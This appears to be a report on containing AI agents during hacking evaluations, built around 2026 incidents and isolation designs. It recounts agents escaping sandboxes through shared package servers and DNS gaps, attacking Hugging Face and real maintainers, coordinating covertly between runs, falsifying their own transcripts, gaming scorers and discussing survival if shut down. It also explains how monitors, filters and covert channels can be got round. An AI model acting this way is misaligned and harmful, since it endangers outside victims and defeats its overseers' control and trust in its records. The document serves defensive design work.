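A site can also make stolen keys less useful by replacing its keys often. A heat channel at 8 bits per hour needs 32 hours to send a 256-bit key, so a site that changed the key every day would replace it before the channel could finish. Daily changes would not stop a channel that can send the key in seconds, so the site would still have to keep receivers out of range or keep the key out of the enclosure.

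## What AI agents have done at the edges of their tests

In several incidents that developers and testers disclosed in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems over ordinary network connections, not by sound, radio or heat. Some testers had allowed internet access, others had left it on by mistake, and at OpenAI in July, agents forced their way onto the internet. Better hardware can correct a mistake or resist an attack, but it doesn't help when testers choose to allow access.

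### Access forced: OpenAI in July

OpenAI's sandboxes for its hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, had no direct internet access. Agents could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages, so OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated. However, the server, which many sandboxes shared, could fetch packages from the internet, and this gave the agents an indirect path to the internet.

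The first signs of trouble came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet. It could not download them, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, and on 26 June some gained administrator rights over it.

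OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it crashed. OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

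The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through another flaw in the package server. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then attacked OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of computers that supported its virtual machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the decisive alert to 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

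On 9 July two agents each gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When the second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, OpenAI's outbound filter blocked it. The agent then went through the package server, which the filter had to allow, so a stricter filter on the direct route would have made no difference.

An offline package cache would have closed this path, because an agent that took control of it would have gained only the packages in it. The agents could probably still have attacked OpenAI's research cluster, which they reached without leaving the company's network. An air gap around an evaluation therefore has to separate it from the developer's other computers as well as from the internet.

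The separation between runs failed too. At OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined messages and transcripts from the incident. They counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate, because the data missed a small part of the activity and the investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the data.

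OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share of them took part. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the evaluation.

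The agents soon worked out the expected answers, but wrote that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and did not join. Another proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but a different agent vetoed the idea. These refusals did not stop the attack, because hundreds of other agents carried on.

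### Access granted: the UK institute's test

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its own incident, which took place from 25 to 28 July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks with internet access switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

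The agents went beyond the limits of the task, which nothing on the network enforced, but none escaped its sandbox. OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the totals may exaggerate the difference between the models. A mistake in the instructions also made some runs look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

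AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute had not been watching the evaluation itself in real time. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Access misconfigured: Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI again

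Anthropic (2026) found four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each agent was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

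Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

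The same outside partner built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic does not name it, but the testing company Irregular says one of its customers first disclosed the problem on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its first report. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company name for one exercise without noticing that it matched a real web domain. In a few runs, models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. OpenAI's models did the same in an Irregular test that also gave them internet access by mistake.

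These incidents were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six runs in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. AISI's figure was one run in 12. The rates are not directly comparable, since AISI counted any out-of-bounds action on the internet and was running one very difficult exercise. Even a rate as low as Irregular's matters, because it runs thousands of simulations before each release. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

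OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, a month after announcing stronger sandboxes. An internal model was working on an information-search task and was not allowed to use the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

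Monitoring worked much better in September than in July, but not well enough. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected the activity within 15 minutes, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first forbidden connection. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed.

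| Incident | Outside access | What gave way | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Forced | Virtual machines, the package server and the separation between runs | 11 days from outside access to the decisive alert |
| AISI, July | Granted | Limits written into the task | Up to 3 days before detection |
| Anthropic's models, partner's tests | Misconfigured | An internet block that was missing | About 7 months before Anthropic found the oldest case |
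| OpenAI, September | Misconfigured | The filter on name lookups | 15 minutes to detect, 2.5 hours to stop |

The September case is borderline between misconfigured and forced, because the agent had to find the gap, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection from the start.

Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an agent could finish an attack long before most of these testers noticed. Searching afterwards is slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Leaving the network cable out would have kept them offline regardless of the configuration file.

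Newer models do not reliably behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30%. But AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant hostile code in software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

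### What an agent can learn from inside

An agent can find out a lot about its testers without leaving the sandbox. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only network connection was to internal services that passed its requests to language models. They told it to learn as much as possible about where it was and why it was there.

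The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of the employee running the agent. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, described part of the institute's internal systems, and reconstructed an accurate history of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. Most of this came from ordinary details that engineers leave in settings, certificates and file names. After each round the researchers removed or hid more of these details, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

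The experiment shows what an agent can discover when asked to look, but not how often agents do so unprompted. An air gap would not have hidden most of these details, because they were already inside the sandbox. Testers can use neutral names and run fewer services in the sandbox, but AISI warns that an unusually empty environment can also suggest to an agent that it is being tested.

Staff names matter most if an agent tries to influence people, since a message that mentions the right colleague is more convincing. Hardware details could help an agent look for weaknesses or a covert channel suited to the machine.

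### How an agent differs from a spy

Research on air gaps usually assumes a human attacker who has planted malware on an isolated computer and is waiting nearby for its signals. An agent under test can run code from the start, but it lacks things that such an attacker can arrange in advance, such as a nearby receiver.

The strongest agents' software skills are now comparable to those of a well-funded hacking group. Agents at OpenAI combined several previously unknown flaws in real products within days. In October, OpenAI published tests in which it told its strongest agents to look for weaknesses and gave some of them source code and documentation. Some agents escaped virtual machines, found limited paths to the outside or communicated between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI and DIGIT.

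None of the incidents above involved an attempt to send data across a room by radio or sound. A program can easily vary a processor's workload to produce a signal, but researchers who build such channels adjust the sender while watching what the receiver picks up. An isolated agent gets no such feedback, so it would have to guess how strong its signal was, how noisy the room was and whether anything was receiving it.

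Spies are also more persistent than agents. Some of the toolkits that ESET studied were active for years, while an agent usually stops when its run ends. A run can still last long enough for a slow leak. Anthropic's longest run lasted about 34 hours, and a heat channel would need 32 hours to send a 256-bit key. Agents can also continue each other's work. At OpenAI, the agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task, and the successor then directed hundreds of other agents. Testers can prevent such handoffs by wiping every machine between runs.

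In the 2026 incidents, the agents were mostly trying to pass their tests, rather than seeking particular secrets as a spy would. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned task. An agent with this motive has little reason to signal to a stranger outside the building, but good reason to look for the scoring program, the answers or another agent that has them. At an isolated site, all of these are inside.

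A site built to test future models should not depend on their pursuing only a good score. Some agents in the July incident stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group. Others took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a public German wiki, where some posts discussed how to preserve information if individual agents were shut down.

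The agent's greatest disadvantage is that it has no receiver outside, while a spy can plant one in advance. The wiki shows that agents can create a meeting place on the internet, but they needed a connection to do it. A copy of the same model outside might guess the code, but someone would first have to connect that copy to a microphone or an antenna.

Spies can recruit, bribe or threaten staff, but an agent can only write text that staff may read, and staff at an isolated site expect trouble from it. They may also see the text only after a run has ended, when the agent can no longer respond to their doubts. In AISI's incident, the agent's attempt to influence the software maintainer failed, even though it could send several messages under different names. An agent would do better with a request that looked routine, such as asking for a missing package or for help with a broken task. Staff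 at a test site deal with such requests every day, and a request caused by a genuine fault would look the same.

### Why parallel agents can supply both ends of a channel

A covert channel needs a sender, a receiver and a signal that both understand. An air gap makes it hard to arrange a receiver only when that receiver is outside the site. If testers run many agents at once, each agent has possible receivers on the same servers, often built from the same model.

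Copies of one model are well suited to this because they have had the same training, so they tend to look in similar places and interpret notes in similar ways. At OpenAI, more than 50 agents found the main July message board within a few hours, though no one had told them it existed. OpenAI also suspects that its models learned to cooperate during training, in tasks where it allowed them to communicate, and then did the same in tasks where it didn't. The model behind most of the attack had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use.

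Agents can use what other agents leave in public even when they aren't copies of each other. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

When there are many runs, contact between agents is likely even if few seek it. Suppose a site starts 5,000 runs, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a message where others could find it. The chance that at least one leaves a message is 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5,000). If 1 run in 100 looks for messages, about 50 will be looking. The first reply shows both sides that the channel works, which is feedback that an agent signalling across an isolation barrier does not get.

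The easiest channels are shared services, such as a package server or a common disk. If testers remove those, agents on the same computer still share processors, memory and cooling. Channels through this shared hardware are slow, but researchers have achieved 20 bits per second between two graphics processors in one server, which is fast enough to send a 32-byte password in about 13 seconds.

Contact between agents spoils the measurement and also spreads access. In July, agents divided the work, and a credential that one found became available to all of them. In an isolated enclosure, an agent with no other way out could send a message through another agent whose transcript the researchers were about to export. Only running each test on separate hardware, or one at a time on a freshly wiped machine, removes most of these possibilities.

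### Which routes matter most

The table ranks the routes by how likely an agent is to use them and how much harm could follow. The top rows are based on real incidents, but those all took place on connected systems, so the ranking of the lower rows is mostly judgement.

| Route | Likelihood | Possible harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connection that testers left on by mistake | High | High: attacks on real systems | Evidence: Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI's September incident |
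| A transitive path through a shared service | High if the service has an outside link | Very high: many agents can use it at once | Evidence: OpenAI's July incident |
| Contact between runs | High when many runs share machines or services | Medium: invalid scores, and wider access for every agent | Evidence: Wijk and colleagues, AISI |
| Cheating or tampering with records inside the enclosure | High | Medium: wrong conclusions about the model | Evidence: Wijk and colleagues, AISI |
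| Escape from a sandbox to its host | Medium for the strongest agents | High if weights or keys are on the same network | Evidence for the escape, judgement for the harm |
| Hostile or misleading content in exported logs | Medium | Medium to high: depends on who or what reads them | Mostly judgement |
| Persuading staff to carry something out | Low to medium | High: people can get round any barrier | Mostly judgement, with one failed attempt on an outsider |
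| A physical channel to an outside receiver | Low | Medium: keys and short files, but not a large model's weights | Judgement, from laboratory experiments |

Internet access that testers grant on purpose isn't in the table because they control its likelihood. AISI's incident shows that the potential harm from such access belongs near the top.

Cheating ranks high because it is so common. AISI has found it in all of its hacking evaluations. In the July incident, agents also studied how to alter the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the changes were small. An agent can falsify records without sending anything outside the test environment. Developers who trusted such records might release a dangerous model or misjudge its abilities.

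The evidence on exported logs is indirect. During AISI's incident, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, but this was on the open internet, not in a transcript.

The order changes once a site disconnects its network cables. The top two routes become much less likely, though somebody could still reconnect a cable or bring in a laptop with its own mobile connection. The main dangers are then contact between runs, tampering and whatever people carry out of the site, none of which an air gap prevents. Sandbox escape also becomes more serious if the site holds the model's weights.

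Physical channels rank last unless the site has reason to expect a receiver. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model's secrets might provide one, perhaps after planting instructions in files the agent reads. The agent would then use its skill and access to transmit the secrets to the service's antenna. No public case has involved an agent and a spy working together this way, but a site that holds valuable weights or unpublished attack methods would attract both.

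## How isolated test sites are built and what they cost

Agents in the 2026 incidents got out over ordinary network connections, so the main decision in building a test site is which connections to keep. The designs below range from live internet access to no link. The first three work with a model on a developer's remote servers, but the last two need the model on site because a remote model requires a two-way link.

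### Five designs compared

| Design | What crosses the edge | What enforces the limit | One failure that opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored internet access | Almost any traffic, both ways | Staff and programs that stop a run once they notice a problem | A missed or late alert |
| Filtering proxy | Requests to approved sites, and the replies | Rules in software | An approved site that relays requests or stores what agents write |
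| Offline cache behind software controls | Logs, logins and other operating data; new pages and packages between runs | Firewalls and virtual machines | A flaw in a service that still has an outside link |
| Inward diode with guarded output | Weights, tasks and packages in; checked results out | Hardware on the way in, content rules on the way out | A guard that releases a harmful file, or a cable that bypasses the diode |
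| Full air gap | Whatever staff carry | The missing link, and the people who handle the media | A reconnected cable or one bad delivery |

Monitored internet access gives the most realistic test, but monitoring can stop an agent only after it has acted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern about a run. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

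A filtering proxy limits which websites an agent can visit, but the agent may be able to use a permitted site to reach others. OpenAI ran a service called WebCache, which let some research runs reach internet content under central controls. On 26 May, according to OpenAI, agents used it to find six exposed access tokens for Hugging Face and create a repository there. One agent then set up a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

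An offline cache avoids this only if staff choose its contents before the run and requests for anything else fail. A server that fetches missing items when an agent asks for them is a filtering proxy that also stores what it fetches. OpenAI's package server worked this way in July.

The diode and air-gap designs are similar because the same files have to cross in both. A diode and guard can move them in minutes without anyone handling a disc, but a guard with a faulty rule makes the same mistake on every file. A person carrying one disc a day also makes mistakes, but has fewer chances to repeat them.

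### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI rebuilt its research environment in stages. Immediately after the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet tools, then reviewed the workloads one by one. By 18 August, it required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and enough separate network controls that one compromised sandbox or service alone would not open a path to the internet.

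According to the technical report on the incident, high-risk code runs in virtual machines. One set of network controls applies to the sandbox, and an independent set applies to the surrounding cluster. High-risk runs may use only a cached internet service, while other research can fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case.

Two layers help much less when both make the same exception. For example, if an evaluation needs a metrics service to collect data on machine performance, the sandbox's filter and the cluster's firewall must both allow that traffic. An agent that exploits one flaw to take over the service then gets past both layers, unless something else limits where the service can connect.

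The August controls did not prevent the September incident. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days afterwards. OpenAI has since taken all frontier training off the live internet, and says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards exist. The models now search and browse saved copies of real web pages. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes the sandboxes as restricted containers inside lightweight virtual machines, with firewalls around the physical servers.

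This is an offline cache behind software controls, the third design in the table, not an air gap. Huxiu lists metrics, logs and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs) among the outside connections that remain. According to Constantin, OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now because it needs some outside links to run and monitor its tests.

Hardware could meet part of that need. An outward diode with a guard could carry the logs and metrics, and a site can run its own authentication service. OpenAI would also have to move inside the site every other service that has a two-way link, and that may be the larger job.

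OpenAI set agents to break the new enclosure, and they used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At a hypothetical $10 per million, 200 billion tokens would cost $2 million. Some agents got a metrics service to contact outside addresses for them. Others ran in separate virtual machines with no network or shared writable files, but exchanged messages through the timing of a shared processor cache.

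Most of these tests gave the agents hints about where to look or how to encode a message. Huxiu reports that some people think a defender should give the attacker every advantage, while others complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools. Hints make a test more likely to expose flaws but less useful for estimating how often an agent would find them alone.

OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to open-source projects such as gVisor and Kata Containers, which also helps other users of that software. Its agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. This matters because its barrier consists largely of software.

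### What other testers and governments have chosen

Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, as Constantin reports. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its own security changes and said that work remained. The sandboxing toolkit that AISI shares with other evaluators relies on software isolation.

Australia has issued the most specific government guidance. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to isolate any agents they use, control how systems interact and apply overlapping layers of protection. Its *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, covers hacking tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or testers have reduced the model's safeguards.

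The November guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its key actions are to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, rehearse emergency shutdowns, and fix weaknesses found in earlier tests. The list doesn't mention data diodes or air gaps, and a tester could follow it with any of the five designs. Rehearsing shutdowns matters most when the agent has live internet access.

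OpenAI's published plans don't rely on diodes or a physical air gap either. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a combination of alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### Security levels for model weights

Work on protecting model weights has gone further towards physical isolation. RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional attackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should also stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should also stop their top-priority operations.

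RAND recommended early work on completely isolated networks for training and research, and on physical limits to how much data can leave a network that holds model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly security level 3, below the levels meant to withstand attacks by states.

The levels measure how well a site protects against thieves, not how well it contains its own agent. The two aims overlap once the model is inside the site, because an agent that controls the evaluation machines is a kind of insider.

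Physical bandwidth limits suit a test site because model weights are much larger than test results. If the outward link can carry at most one gigabyte a day, sending out a terabyte of weights would take at least 1,000 days, even if an agent controlled every byte. Smaller secrets could still fit within that limit, so they would need a guard.

### Would a diode have stopped the July attack?

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta proposes an isolated network with its own package server, which receives approved software through an inward diode. Dutta, a marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, claims that this design would have blocked the attack at every stage.

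The claim is right about the agents' way out. If the package server's only link had been an inward diode, the flaw they exploited on 8 July would not have let them send any requests to the internet, so they could not have attacked Hugging Face.

This holds only if the diode is the sole connection, so adding one to OpenAI's existing network would not have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to host the model inside the enclosure, and to remove or bring inside any web cache, monitoring service or cloud connection that agents could reach.

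A diode would not have stopped the agents from communicating with each other. In May they built their first message board using shared credentials that OpenAI had issued, without exploiting any flaw. In July they wrote messages in folder names. A server that receives all its packages through a diode can still let agents create files or folders, so the agents could have kept sharing methods, taken over the server together and attacked any other machine in the enclosure.

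To keep runs from exchanging messages through a shared package server, testers can give each run its own server and delete it afterwards. If the packages fill 500 gigabytes and 1,000 runs happen at once, full copies would need 500 terabytes of storage. It is cheaper to give all the servers read-only access to one stored copy, with a small private area for each run's changes. Runs that read the same disk can still slow each other down, and they might use those delays to signal each other, but this channel is much weaker than a server where they can leave messages.

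Dutta also suggests keeping the original test data and solutions in a protected zone and sending approved copies to the agents through a diode. This stops an agent from altering the originals, but testers would still have to remove any answers from the copies before sending them.

With a diode in place, the agents would have spent the 11 days before the decisive alert attacking the test site instead of Hugging Face. This would have spared the outside victims, though it would still have ruined the evaluation and perhaps endangered the model's weights.

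### Moving the model and its monitors inside

The computers are likely to be the largest direct cost of a diode or air-gapped site. Suppose a test has 5,000 runs that each generate five million tokens, and one server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all the runs it handles. The test needs 25 billion tokens, which would take one server about 145 days. Twenty servers would finish in just over a week. They may then stand idle in the sealed enclosure until the next test, whereas machines in a developer's ordinary cluster can be used for other projects.

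OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored, although the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring the 20 servers' work would require the equivalent of four more. If the monitors ran outside the site, the site would have to send them a detailed live record of the agent's work, which is the kind of output that a guard handles worst.

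Isolation also slows updates. Each new version of the model requires another shipment of weights, followed by checks. Missing packages cause delays more often, because testers may notice them only during a run. The average wait is 12 hours with daily deliveries and three and a half days with weekly ones. Many runs would end before the package arrived, so it is worth preparing a large, well-chosen cache beforehand.

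An outward diode can carry alerts to staff elsewhere, but they cannot send a stop command back through it. Either someone has to be at the site, or the enclosure needs an automatic shutdown. This can be a timer that ends the run unless a person on site renews permission every few hours, or an internal monitor that cuts power to the agent's machines. A false alarm from the monitor can waste a day's work.

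A delayed shutdown does less harm when the agent cannot reach outside networks. A site with live internet access needs someone to respond within minutes. At an air-gapped site, the main harms from a slow response are spoiled results, damaged machines and more time for the agent to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI's changes show how disruptive it is to rebuild a site in a hurry, even without diodes. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads for its Astra model had yet to be moved. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. These delays came from converting a large research network already in use, so they don't show what a new test site would cost.

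### Tests that lose realism or become impossible

An agent that fails a test offline might have succeeded with internet access. Real attackers can look up manuals, download tools and read reports of newly discovered flaws. A cached web includes only the pages someone chose to save, and those pages can't process a login, respond to a query or show later updates. A test without internet access may therefore underestimate the danger, which is a worse mistake than overestimating it when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

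Every run sees the same cached pages, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from a change on the web. Testers can also search the cache for answers and remove them before the test. They can build working copies of websites inside the enclosure, as research environments such as WebArena do, but someone has to maintain each copy. Testers could estimate how much the cache lowers scores by comparing results on harmless tasks run online and offline, but the gap might be different for hacking tasks.

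Missing resources can also make a task impossible, as with the spreadsheet task that led an OpenAI agent to attack the package server in May. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local copy of a social media site, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used it to change the post.

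Training rewarded the agent for succeeding. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack. During the hacking evaluation, agents with more room to reason could also be more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

A stricter enclosure can encourage agents to attack it if testers remove resources without adjusting the tasks. Before a run, testers can check that a known solution works using only what the enclosure contains. They can also tell the agent which resources are missing and let it end a task by reporting that the task is impossible. None of this guarantees good behaviour, but it removes a common reason for agents to probe the enclosure.

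Impossible tasks also distort scores. Some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks may be impossible, according to its creators. A model that solved 350 tasks would score 39% on the full set. If the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved are all impossible and testers exclude them, its score would be 50%. Moving the test offline could break more tasks, and anyone comparing the new score with an older one would mistake the resulting decrease for a drop in skill.

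### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who work through the developer's interface need a two-way link, so they can't use a diode or an air gap. Their best available barrier is a relay that connects the sandbox to that interface and nothing else. To reach other systems, an agent would first have to exploit a flaw in the relay or in the developer's service.

Hurel and colleagues write that developers, fearing for their own security, restrict deeper access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a sound assessment. The paper proposes a matrix that pairs six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, with each kind of security risk and rates the severity of each combination. The developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for the accompanying controls.

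Two of those risks, stolen credentials and access that continues after the project ends, arise even when an evaluator only sends queries. Short-lived keys reduce both. For deeper access, the rating should help a developer offer something between query-only access and the full weights, such as selected internal numbers. Google supported the project and frontier laboratories took part in its workshops, so the framework has a fair chance of reflecting what developers would accept. It does not cover government regulators.

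If an outside test needs a diode or an air gap, the developer and the evaluator have to decide who hosts it.

| Arrangement | Strongest practical barrier | Who takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's sandbox with the developer's interface | A relay that connects only to the model | The developer issues credentials; the evaluator can't inspect the system behind the interface |
| Evaluator's tasks in the developer's enclosure | Diode or air gap | The evaluator may expose secret tasks and depends on the developer's logs |
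| Developer's weights at the evaluator's site | Diode or air gap | The developer may lose its weights |

Strict isolation is probably easiest when the developer hosts the tests, since the weights don't have to leave the company. But this makes the evaluator less independent, because the developer controls the machines, decides when the evaluator may enter, and could learn the test questions and train later models on them. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using some tasks only once and bringing its own staff to watch the runs.

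Tests before release often use versions of a model that are still in development. A new version may need only an internal transfer if the tests run at the developer's site, but testing at the evaluator's site requires another secure delivery for each one. With these deliveries, an evaluator who has two weeks to test a model could lose several days to transport and checks.

### Air gaps or layers of software

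After the July incident, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that an air gap "kind of isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said testers should definitely consider one. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, asked in The Stack why sandboxed agents had access to a caching proxy at all, and called that access "entirely unnecessary".

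OpenAI had argued for a more flexible approach before the incident, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The paper calls "airgap" an underspecified term that hides the compromises of isolating connected services, and favours network isolation that lets AI systems work offline, away from untrusted networks. The objection to the word is fair, since people use it for anything from a firewall rule to a locked room with no cables, but it is weaker against a proposal that specifies exactly which links would be removed.

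Both sides have commercial interests. Accenture, Todyl and OPSWAT sell security products or services, while OpenAI would bear the cost and delay of stricter isolation. The evidence from 2026 is more useful than either side's assurances. Software controls failed in July and again in September, and the October tests found more flaws in a system that OpenAI had just strengthened. But OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the run, and in June the staff who responded to an alert let the run continue.

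The remaining disagreement is partly about scale. OpenAI's offline rule covers all its frontier training, where researchers constantly change code, compare results and move work between machines. Air-gapping all of that would disrupt much of the company's research. A hacking evaluation is smaller and more self-contained, so testers could move it to a separate site while training continues behind software controls.
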